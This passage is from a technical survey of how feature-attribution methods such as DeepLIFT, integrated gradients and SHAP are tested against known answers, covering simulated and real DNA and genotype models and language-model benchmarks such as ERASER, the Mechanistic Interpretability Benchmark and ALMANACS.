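The XAI-Units results allow a more direct comparison of built and trained networks. DeepLIFT's error on cancellation was 0.175 in the built networks and 0.061 in the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer signals disappear completely. On interactions, DeepLIFT was exact in the built networks but had an error of 0.089 in the trained ones, slightly worse than the Shapley estimate.

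The Shapley error on interactions hardly changed (0.073 and 0.074). One likely reason is that Shapley values use only the outputs for whole categories (0 or 1), where the built and trained networks nearly agree. Integrated gradients also uses values between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data and where the two networks can behave differently. DeepLIFT uses the activations inside the network, which can differ even when the outputs agree. Success on a built network is therefore weaker evidence for DeepLIFT than for a method that depends only on outputs for realistic inputs.

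Some of the error on the trained networks may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods, because Lee and colleagues compare the scores with the truth for the intended function, which the networks learned imperfectly. On the meaningful-zero task, for example, the networks' predictions had an average squared error of 1.1. An experimenter could separate the two sources of error by removing features from the trained network's input and using the measured changes in its output as the truth, as Hesse and colleagues did with their birds. The experimenter would still have to decide which features to remove together and in what order.

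## Tests on DNA and genotype models, where biology supplies the answer

Researchers have used DeepLIFT most in genomics, where a network typically takes a stretch of DNA and predicts whether a protein binds there or how strongly the DNA activates a gene. Few people could judge by eye which DNA letters should matter, but biologists know many of the motifs that regulatory proteins bind to, and laboratories can change DNA and measure the effect. This knowledge provides a data ground truth, but it describes what happens in a cell, and a network may have learned something else.

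### Why genomics adopted DeepLIFT

The usual alternative, in silico mutagenesis, is much slower than DeepLIFT because it needs three new predictions for every letter. Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019), in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, give another reason for preferring DeepLIFT. Regulatory DNA can contain two neighbouring motifs when the cell needs only one. Breaking either motif then barely changes an accurate model's prediction, so in silico mutagenesis gives both low scores. DeepLIFT can avoid this saturation problem, described in the first section, by dividing the credit between the two motifs.

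A typical analysis has four steps:

1. Reduce the model's output to one number. Some networks predict a value for every position, and *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training*, for example, takes the highest one.
2. Choose a reference and run DeepLIFT.
3. At each position, keep only the score of the letter that is actually there.
4. Group the high-scoring stretches from many sequences into recurring patterns, and compare these with known motifs.

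The first two steps leave a lot of room for choice. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, warn that how a profile is reduced to a single number can strongly affect the scores. The choice of reference also varies. Movva and colleagues used shuffled sequences, as did *ETNet*, which predicts contacts between regulatory regions. *Cross-Species Prediction* used all zeros, and *Mechanisms underlying divergent responses of genetically distinct macrophages to IL-4* used equal frequencies of the four letters. *Cross-species analysis of enhancer logic using deep learning* used 500 randomly chosen regions from its own data. Two studies that both report "DeepLIFT scores" may therefore have used quite different references.

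### Two motifs planted in random DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on simulated DNA in their 2017 paper. They generated 200-letter background sequences and inserted motifs for two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, at random, non-overlapping positions. Each sequence had up to three copies of each motif. The sequences were split equally into four groups: both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. One network learned three tasks: predicting whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were.

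A motif is not a fixed word. At each position some letters are more likely than others, so a stretch of DNA can match it well or badly. The log-odds score measures the strength of a match by comparing the probability of each letter under the motif with its probability in the background:

$$\text{match} = \sum_i \log \frac{p_i(\text{letter at } i)}{q(\text{letter at } i)}.$$

A G with a probability of 0.9 in the motif and 0.2 in the background adds about 1.5 (using natural logarithms). A letter with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.3 subtracts about 2.3.

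Grading the matches is necessary because background DNA contains motif-like words by chance. GATAA, one of the words that GATA1 binds to, should appear on a given strand about once in every three background sequences. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore took the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence, added up the attribution over each match, and plotted the total against the strength of the match. They wanted the scores to have five properties:

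- TAL1 matches score high on the TAL1 task, and GATA1 matches score high on the GATA1 task.
- Each motif scores low on the other motif's task.
- Stronger matches get higher scores.
- On the task that requires both motifs, both score high.
- On that task, they score higher in sequences that contain both motifs than in sequences with only one.

| Method | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation times input | Credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task, overrated weak matches and did not score motifs higher when both were present |
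| Gradient times input | Overrated weak matches and sometimes missed TAL1 on the task requiring both |
| Integrated gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1 on the task requiring both |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | Sometimes missed TAL1 on the task requiring both |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel throughout | Gave noisier scores |

A strong TAL1 match counts as "missed" if its total score was zero or less even though the sequence contained both motifs. DeepLIFT missed none when it used RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, and using Rescale in the convolutional layers reduced the noise.

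The minimum function from the earlier sections may explain why RevealCancel helped. If the network tests for both motifs by taking the smaller of their detection signals, Rescale and integrated gradients credit only the smaller signal, so a strong TAL1 match next to a weaker GATA1 match may get no credit.

The threshold problem causes the overrated weak matches. With the two gradient-based methods in the table, scores jumped at a match strength of about 7 and then hardly rose. In one sequence, a chance occurrence of CAGTTG got a high score although the TAL1 motif has CAGATG. But expecting scores to rise steadily is partly an assumption about the network, since one that only has to detect whether a motif is present need not respond more to a perfect copy than to a good one.

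The simulation is good evidence that RevealCancel fixes a particular fault, but weaker evidence that DeepLIFT's scores are accurate in general. DeepLIFT's developers chose both the task and the list of properties, and the task requiring both motifs suits their new rule.

A later study on simulated TAL1 and GATA1 data had less encouraging results. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) trained a standard convolutional network to near-perfect accuracy and explained its predictions for five sequences with integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and in silico mutagenesis. Despite the network's accuracy, the scores were noisy, and the methods sometimes disagreed about whether a planted motif had raised or lowered the prediction. Five sequences are too few to show how common these problems are, and the paper was promoting a different kind of network that needs no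 attribution method.

Some of the noise comes from how networks represent DNA. As with the shifted weights in the section on DeepLIFT's calculation, a constant shared by all four letters at a position makes no difference in a real sequence, but it still shows up in a gradient. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* tested a correction on synthetic DNA with a known answer for every letter. The correction consistently improved the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a related method.

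### Four hundred planted variants among half a million

Genotype models take a person's genetic variants as input instead of a continuous stretch of DNA. Each input value is usually the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) a person has of the less common version of a variant. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained networks to predict height from more than 500,000 variants in about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

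To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants to one network's training data, 100 of each type:

- **Additive:** each copy has the same effect.
- **Dominant:** one copy has about the same effect as two.
- **Recessive:** only two copies have an effect.
- **Epistatic:** two variants affect height in combination, but neither does much alone.

The effects were small. The intended correlations with height ranged from 0.018 to 0.070, so a single variant accounted for at most about 0.5% of the variation.

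Reynolds and Pan used Captum's DeepLIFT, with each variant's most common genotype as the reference. They ranked the variants by their average absolute scores over about 33,000 people, so the test concerns which variants matter across a population rather than in a single prediction. The table shows the share of planted variants that reached the top 1% of each ranking. A random ranking would get 0.01. The last row shows the result of a conventional genetic analysis that tests each variant separately, without a neural network.

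| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| One variant at a time | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepLIFT found recessive variants no more often than chance and fewer than half as many dominant variants as the conventional analysis did. Integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP had almost the same results as DeepLIFT, both with and without SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad raised recall by about 0.21 for each of these three methods but by almost nothing for the fourth, the gradient, so the average gain was about 0.16.

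The reference probably explains the divide, although this is an inference from the formulas and not a finding of Reynolds and Pan. Only 10% to 14% of people carried each planted dominant variant. Everyone else had the reference genotype, so DeepLIFT gave the variant a score of exactly zero for at least 86% of people, which lowered its average. The gradient has no reference and can be large even for people without the variant. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the inputs, so almost nobody matches the reference exactly. The resulting scores do not fully cancel out when averaged, and the size of what remains depends on how strongly the network responds to the variant. SmoothGrad may therefore have helped DeepLIFT largely by making it behave more like the gradient.

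If so, DeepLIFT's low recall was not simply an error. For a person without a variant, it is correct that the variant contributed nothing relative to the usual genotype, but that result isn't very useful for finding variants that matter to a minority of people.

To measure precision, Reynolds and Pan trained a separate network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys. Each decoy was a real variant whose values they had shuffled among the participants, so it was equally common but unrelated to height. If a ranking picks up useless variants at random, it should pick up as many useless real ones as decoys. Precision is therefore

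$$1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top group}}{\text{real variants in the top group}}.$$

Among the 11,703 variants in the top 1%, precision was 0.92 for the gradient (about 900 decoys) and 0.77 for DeepLIFT (about 2,200 decoys). SmoothGrad raised DeepLIFT's precision to 0.85.

A composite score combined recall, precision and how much the scores varied among ten separately trained networks. The plain gradient scored highest at 0.661, while DeepLIFT scored 0.528 without SmoothGrad and 0.639 with it. The plain gradient had only a small lead over the smoothed methods, and its recall was slightly lower than theirs.

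Both halves of the test use the data ground truth. The planted variants were correlated with height, but the network did not have to use a variant that explained less than 0.5% of the variation. It may never have learned the 80% of epistatic variants that every method missed. A network can also give weight to a decoy by chance, and a high score for that decoy is then faithful. Altering each planted variant and measuring how much the predictions changed would have helped to separate these cases.

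People inherit neighbouring variants together, so changing one variant alone can produce a combination that no participant has. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that a deletion test that resets variants one by one favours methods that score variants independently. The paper proposes a method based on genotypes that occur in real participants. A second test, which replaces each altered genotype with the nearest real one, favours this method. The paper reports both tests and puts more weight on the first, which is biased against its own method.

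### Known binding sites

Real binding sites are a harder test than planted motifs, because nobody controls what else in the DNA helps to predict binding. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, first surveyed how genomics researchers usually check their attributions. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and its answers agreed with a human reader's 98% of the time on a sample of 100. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on inspecting the results by eye, and only 2.81% ran laboratory experiments. Most papers presented one to three successful examples and mentioned no failures.

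They then ran a larger test with five regulatory proteins, three genomic models and five methods: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at the others. The models learned to tell bound sequences from unbound ones. For each bound sequence with a site listed in UniBind, a database of binding sites, the researchers found the window with the highest total attribution and measured how much of it overlapped the site.

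The table gives the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models. The share of sequences with a known site is the published count of those sequences divided by the published total, which includes unbound sequences.

| Protein | Why they chose it | Model accuracy | Sequences with a known site | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Strong, clear motif | 95% | 41% | Above 0.5 |
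| GATA1 | Short motif | 94% | 35% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MAX | Strong, clear motif | 89% | 26% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds DNA rich in G and C | 87% | 11% | Near zero |
| TBP | Binds DNA rich in A and T | 85% | 5% | Near zero |

The attributions did well on CTCF, but every method failed on SP1 and TBP. MAX, which was expected to be easy, also proved difficult. Even for the difficult proteins, Zhou, Huang and Li could find individual sequences where the scores closely matched the binding site, so a few good examples are weak evidence that a method works.

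The methods also disagreed with each other. The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods, and about zero for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian. These correlations cover every letter, including the many whose order hardly matters. Some pairs agreed better on the top 20 letters. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had an average Jaccard index of 0.494 (the number of letters both methods picked divided by the number that either picked), which is equivalent to sharing about 13 of the 20.

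In a deletion test on CTCF, Zhou, Huang and Li replaced each method's highest-ranked letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. The prediction fell fastest with in silico mutagenesis and slowest with DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. In silico mutagenesis has an advantage in this test because it also scores letters by changing them. DeepLIFT may have been at a disadvantage because its original rules don't cover the attention and gating in these models, so the result depends on how the software handles them.

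Zhou, Huang and Li suggest that overall base composition confuses the attributions for SP1 and TBP, but the model may be using composition to make its predictions. They matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length, but did not report matching them by composition. If they did not, a model could recognise many SP1 sequences just by counting Gs and Cs. A faithful attribution for such a model would spread the credit over the whole sequence, and its highest-scoring window would be almost anywhere.

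Two of their other results fit this explanation. In the deletion test, predictions for SP1 and TBP stayed high whichever method chose the letters to delete, as they would if no small group of letters mattered much. Known sites were also scarce for these two proteins. If about half of the sequences were bound, roughly four in five bound CTCF sequences had a known site, compared with one in ten for TBP. When most bound sequences lack a recognisable site, a model may well learn to use other features. Zhou, Huang and Li note that a model can be accurate by using such shortcuts, and that its explanations would then highlight them.

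### Reporter assays and laboratory mutations

A binding site in a database may do nothing in a particular cell, so a more direct check is to measure what the DNA does. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers attach each of thousands of DNA fragments to a copy of a gene, put them into cells and count how much RNA each one produces. Movva and colleagues trained a network on an assay of about 487,000 overlapping fragments. Because neighbouring fragments differed by only five letters at each end, the experimenters who ran the assay could estimate each letter's contribution without a neural network.

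Movva and colleagues compared these estimates with DeepLIFT's scores at about 328,000 places that matched a known motif, and found a correlation of 0.43. It rose to 0.86 when they averaged the scores over all the matches to each of 1,934 motifs, which shows that DeepLIFT's scores reflect which motifs tend to matter. But averaging makes the test easier as well as removing noise, because the scores only have to be right on average for each motif. The correlation of 0.43 is a better guide to how accurate the scores are for a particular sequence.

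Neither figure could have been close to 1, because the measurements were noisy. Repeated runs of the assay correlated at only 0.40 with each other, and the network's predictions correlated at 0.28 with the measurements. Both sets of scores also came from the same experiment, so shared errors could have increased the agreement. Around a motif called ETS, the attributions looked better localized than the laboratory estimates. DeepLIFT highlighted just the six core letters, while the estimates were raised across about 200.

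The average scores also matched what biologists know about particular cells. The motif for HNF4, a protein important in the liver, scored high in liver cells but not in blood cells, and the motifs for two known repressors had some of the most negative scores. The highest-scoring motif, TCTCGCGAGA, was not well understood. A benchmark based only on established motifs would count its high score as a mistake, but Movva and colleagues think the motif may have a substantial effect on gene activity.

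For the effects of single mutations, they switched to in silico mutagenesis. A separate laboratory experiment had found 40 variants that significantly changed a fragment's activity, and the model predicted the right direction for 32 of them, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* also compared in silico mutagenesis with laboratory experiments, which had mutated six regulatory regions letter by letter, but it used SHAP's version of DeepLIFT to display the important letters.

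In *Analysis of long and short enhancers in melanoma cell states*, the researchers used scores from the same version of DeepLIFT to choose binding sites, then mutated those sites and measured the effect with a reporter gene. This can confirm that a highlighted site matters, but it can't reveal important sites that the attribution missed. Zhou, Huang and Li therefore recommend choosing sites at random from the whole range of scores, including known sites with low scores, and fixing the list before the experiment starts.

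### When the scores and the biology disagree

Unlike the other methods in these comparisons, in silico mutagenesis directly measures how the model's prediction changes when the sequence is mutated. If the model predicts that a mutation will raise activity and the laboratory finds a fall, the error must lie in the model or the measurement, not in an attribution rule. The 32 correct directions out of 40 are therefore evidence about the model, and don't show whether DeepLIFT describes that model accurately.

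DeepLIFT scores can differ from laboratory results even when the model is perfect. When a cell needs only one of two motifs, mutating either one alone has no effect, so laboratory mutations and in silico mutagenesis both give each motif a score of zero. DeepLIFT can instead divide the credit between them. Both answers are right, but a benchmark based on single mutations would count DeepLIFT's as an error.

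A mismatch with biology can therefore have at least four causes: the attribution misdescribes the model, the model learned something other than the biology, the biological record is incomplete or noisy, or the attribution and the experiment measure different things. Nagai and colleagues stress the second cause, warning that a misleading interpretation may come from a model that generalises poorly rather than from the method used to explain it. They add that laboratory assays differ in noise and biases even when they measure the same activity.

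A match is not conclusive either. If a program searched for CTCF's motif without consulting the network, its hits would overlap very well with the known CTCF sites, and it would pass the test without explaining anything about the model, much as edge detectors did on planted shapes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, make the related point that an attribution represents a model's sensitivity and is not evidence that a protein binds to the DNA.

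Experiments on the model can narrow down the causes. *Global importance analysis* proposes controlled experiments that measure the effect of a whole motif without assuming that its letters' scores add up. Researchers can insert the motif into many random sequences and average the change in the prediction to test whether the motif is enough to affect it. They can also scramble the motif in real sequences to test whether the prediction depends on it.

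For SP1, someone could scramble the known site while keeping the same letters, and separately raise the share of Gs and Cs in sequences without a site. If only the second change affected the prediction, the model would be relying on base composition, and low attribution scores for the site would be correct. If scrambling the site sharply lowered the prediction, low scores for it would be hard to defend. These experiments still depend on how the model responds to edited DNA, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

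## Tests on language models

Words are harder to remove from an input than pixels because no token means "nothing here" in the way that black can in a picture of a digit. Experimenters can delete a token, which may break the grammar. They can also replace the vector that represents it with zeros, which match no real word, or substitute another word, which brings its own meaning. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "film" leaves an ungrammatical one. If the model's output changes after "film" is deleted, the broken grammar may be the cause.

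Attribution is also harder for generated text, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens generated before it. Every output token therefore has its own attribution. To explain a whole passage, most methods add up the output tokens' scores for the words of the prompt and drop their scores for earlier generated tokens.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that direct scores miss indirect effects. Suppose a prompt asks for double the sum of 3 and 4, and the model writes "7" and then "14". The "14" may get 60% of its credit from "7" and 40% from "double", which leaves out the 3 and the 4. If "7" got half its credit from each number, passing its share back gives 30% to "3" and 30% to "4", while "double" keeps its 40%. Walker and Ewetz do this for every token,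 and their faithfulness scores improved by up to 40% on average. To keep the shares positive and adding up to 1, they set negative scores to zero, so a word that made the answer less likely gets no credit.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, helped to popularise two versions of the deletion test. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects and $p(x)$ the model's probability for its original answer. Then

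$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone}).$$

As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, a faithful selection should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the answer depends on the selected words, and a low sufficiency score, because those words are enough to produce the answer. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

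Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 with both words, 0.95 with only one of them and 0.5 with neither. Selecting only "superb" gives a good sufficiency score of 0.03 but a poor comprehensiveness score of 0.03, because "moving" still supports the answer. Selecting both words gives a sufficiency score of 0 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.48.

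*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that passages marked by people may do badly on both scores, even though researchers often use them as a gold standard. Such passages are a standard for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Keeping the number of words equal

Both scores require a cut-off between selected and unselected words, and both involve heavily damaged text. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions that use the scores as probabilities. For sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.9 keeps its vector 90% of the time and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. For comprehensiveness, the same word keeps its vector 10% of the time. The tests then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. If $H$ is the distance they move and $H_0$ is the distance when every vector is zero, then

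$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests favour methods with high average scores, because high scores keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept an expected 80 words and DeepLIFT's scores kept 20. The random scores got a higher soft sufficiency than DeepLIFT's (0.132 against 0.087), although they contain no information about the model.

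Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 keep half the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which keep about a third without changing the order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve.

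With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models Huang and Chan tested, Llama and Mistral. DeepLIFT came second of nine methods on average comprehensiveness for both models, behind a method they introduced in the same paper. However, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, random scores beat DeepLIFT on comprehensiveness for both models. In the example curves they discuss, attribution methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need many words of context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

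The corrected test still replaces vectors with zeros. It also treats scores as probabilities, though DeepLIFT's contributions were not meant to be probabilities. Huang and Chan acknowledge that this kind of test suits their own method because its scores are evenly spread.

### Two conditions for faithfulness

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed in August that an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking one word. They set two conditions:

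- **Agreement.** The scores must predict what each intervention does to the output. If $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the predicted change in the logit and $\Delta \ell$ the measured one, then $|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is a tolerance chosen in advance.
- **Validity.** The model must have had training on inputs altered in this way, so that its response to them means something.

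We can apply the first condition to DeepLIFT using the saturated network from the first section, where each input gets a score of 0.5. The scores correctly predict that removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, but wrongly predict that removing either one alone lowers it by 0.5. Completeness therefore means that the scores correctly predict the effect of a single intervention, which replaces the whole input with the reference.

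The second condition rules out most deletion tests on ordinary language models, because those models never learned to handle missing words. Madsen and colleagues trained a model that meets the condition, Steerling-8B. It learns by restoring words masked at random, so masked words are a normal part of its input. The researchers define a word's attribution as the fall in the logit when a mask replaces that word. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

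When only one word is masked, this attribution meets the agreement condition automatically, because the score is the measured effect of masking that word. The scores may not predict the effect of masking several words together, and no set of scores can do so for every combination in a nonlinear model.

### Sentences with a known subject

Grammar can supply a ground truth without removing anything from the text. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the verb is "smile" rather than "smiles" because its subject is "officers". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, collected about 29,000 samples of this kind from real text and used a parser to find each verb's subject. They attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms to the input words, so the contributions of words that support both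 forms equally should cancel out.

The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, for sentences where the model chose the right form. ALTI-Logit and the two versions of LRP all divide the logit among the tokens. Basic LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes credit through them.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
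| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

The best method depended on the model family, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. They did not test DeepLIFT. Both versions of LRP are gradient times input with modified gradients, so the gap between 0.262 and 0.738 on GPT-2 Small comes entirely from those modifications.

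A mistake in the ground truth can affect scores as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark for how highly it ranked the subject. Using the correct subjects, Arras and colleagues got 0.81.

Even the correct subject is only the data ground truth. In the example, "love" is also plural, so a model could infer from it that the next verb should be plural. An accurate attribution for that model would give "love" some credit, and the test would count this as an error. This may partly explain why even the best method for each model placed only 22% to 41% of its positive credit on the subject. Arras and colleagues also tried a stricter score, based on the assumption that every other word should get zero or less. Most methods did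 worse than chance on it, and the researchers concluded that the assumption was wrong.

### Adding and removing a sentiment word

Comparing two sentences that differ in one place also gives a known answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used 100 such minimal pairs in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. In some, they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment, and in others they extended a neutral sentence with a clause that expressed one.

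Xie and Al-Moubayed scored features inside GPT-2 Small instead of words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a list of 32,768 features, most of them zero for any one sentence. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict sentiment from these features, and computed attributions for the probe. They then checked whether the features that changed between the two sentences in a pair ranked above randomly chosen others. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

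| Edit | SHAP for the sentence | SHAP averaged over many sentences | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment removed | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Sentiment added | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |

Because the probe is linear, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input gave the same averaged results as SHAP. DeepLIFT would also give these results if it used the same references.

GPT-2 did respond to the removals, with its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word moving in the expected direction in 77% of them, compared with 70% of the additions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that removing a word spreads the change over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

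The choice of reference may also explain this result, though the paper does not discuss it. The scores are computed on the edited sentence, so they can miss a feature that the edit removed. Suppose a feature for praise has a weight of 2 and a reference value of 0.1, its average. If an added clause raises the feature from 0 to 3, its score is $2 \times (3 - 0.1) = 5.8$. If deleting "superb" lowers it from 3 to 0, its score is only $2 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.2$, although the feature changed just as much. Attributions had the same problem with missing watermarks in the planted-signal tests. Computing the scores on the original sentence, where the feature is still active, would show whether this is the cause.

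The attributions in this experiment explain the probe, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects of switching features off by the change in GPT-2's own output. The correlation between the scores and these effects was 0.254 for removals and 0.536 for additions. Even correct attributions for the probe could correlate poorly with these effects if GPT-2 uses the features differently.

### Attribution to internal components

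Researchers also use attribution to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. They score attention heads, feed-forward blocks or the connections between them, and get the ground truth by switching parts off. The standard comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which covers four tasks and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

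One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Each prompt has a counterfactual prompt, for example one in which the right answer is "John". To switch a component off, the benchmark replaces its activation with the one it has on the counterfactual prompt. This is less artificial than using a vector of zeros, because the component produces that activation for some input. The counterfactual prompt serves the same purpose as DeepLIFT's reference, so the choice of prompt affects what is being tested. If a random name replaced "John", the task would be to distinguish Mary from someone the original prompt doesn't mention.

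A set of components that remains switched on is called a circuit. Let $m(C)$ be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer when only circuit $C$ is on. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{nothing on})}{m(\text{everything on}) - m(\text{nothing on})}.$$

If the difference is 4 with everything on, −4 with nothing on and 2 with the circuit on, then $f = 6/8 = 0.75$. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring 0.1% of the model, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and plots $f$ against the share $k$ that is on. Mueller and colleagues summarise this curve in two ways:

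$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

CPR measures how well a method finds components that support the answer, and higher is better. CMD measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the whole model's, and 0 is ideal.

In the original comparison, gradient-based attributions and methods that learn which components to keep performed best. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

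In September 2026, a learned method took a large lead on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step does the following:

1. Pick a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores $s_i$ into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, using $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c_k$ is a constant.
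3. Mix each component's original and counterfactual activations according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average equivalent to a version of integrated gradients. Further training corrects them using the model's actual responses. Arora and colleagues also tuned several gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, gradient times input and AttnLRP. Their own method had a significantly higher CPR than all of these. The weaker gradient-based methods differed from it mainly in how they ranked the feed-forward blocks.

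The size of the lead is partly due to the metric. A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out components that oppose the answer. An average CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the original answer far more strongly than the full model does. It also implies an average CMD of at least 4.6, so these circuits are poor copies of the model, even if they are good at producing the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, since the step from 50% to 100% of the model makes up half the area. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that step.

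They therefore introduced a measure called compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the original answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. Their method also has an advantage on CPR because its training maximises the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. It is scored on new examples, so it has not memorised them, but the comparison mostly shows that optimising the logit difference directly works better than estimating it from slopes.

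### Letting a language model judge

The remaining approach replaces the human judge with a machine. An explanation that captures how a model works should help someone predict what the model will do next, a quality known as simulatability. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which GPT-4 makes these predictions.

The benchmark has yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas, generated by filling in the blanks of written scenarios. For each new question, GPT-4 is given ten similar questions, with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, and estimates how likely the model is to say yes. It gets no explanation for the new question, since that might give the answer away. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 can't predict the model's answers well just by solving them.

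For attention and integrated gradients, the explanation listed the 25 highest-scoring tokens. The table shows the average KL divergence between GPT-4's predictions and the behaviour of the two models, where lower is better.

| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
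| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently beat giving no explanation. Mills and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could use a good explanation by replacing the language model with a simple linear formula. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a rough description of the formula and 0.16 with the exact weights. Ten people also made predictions for a sample of the questions. The explanations gave them no clear overall benefit, though some helped them on hiring decisions.

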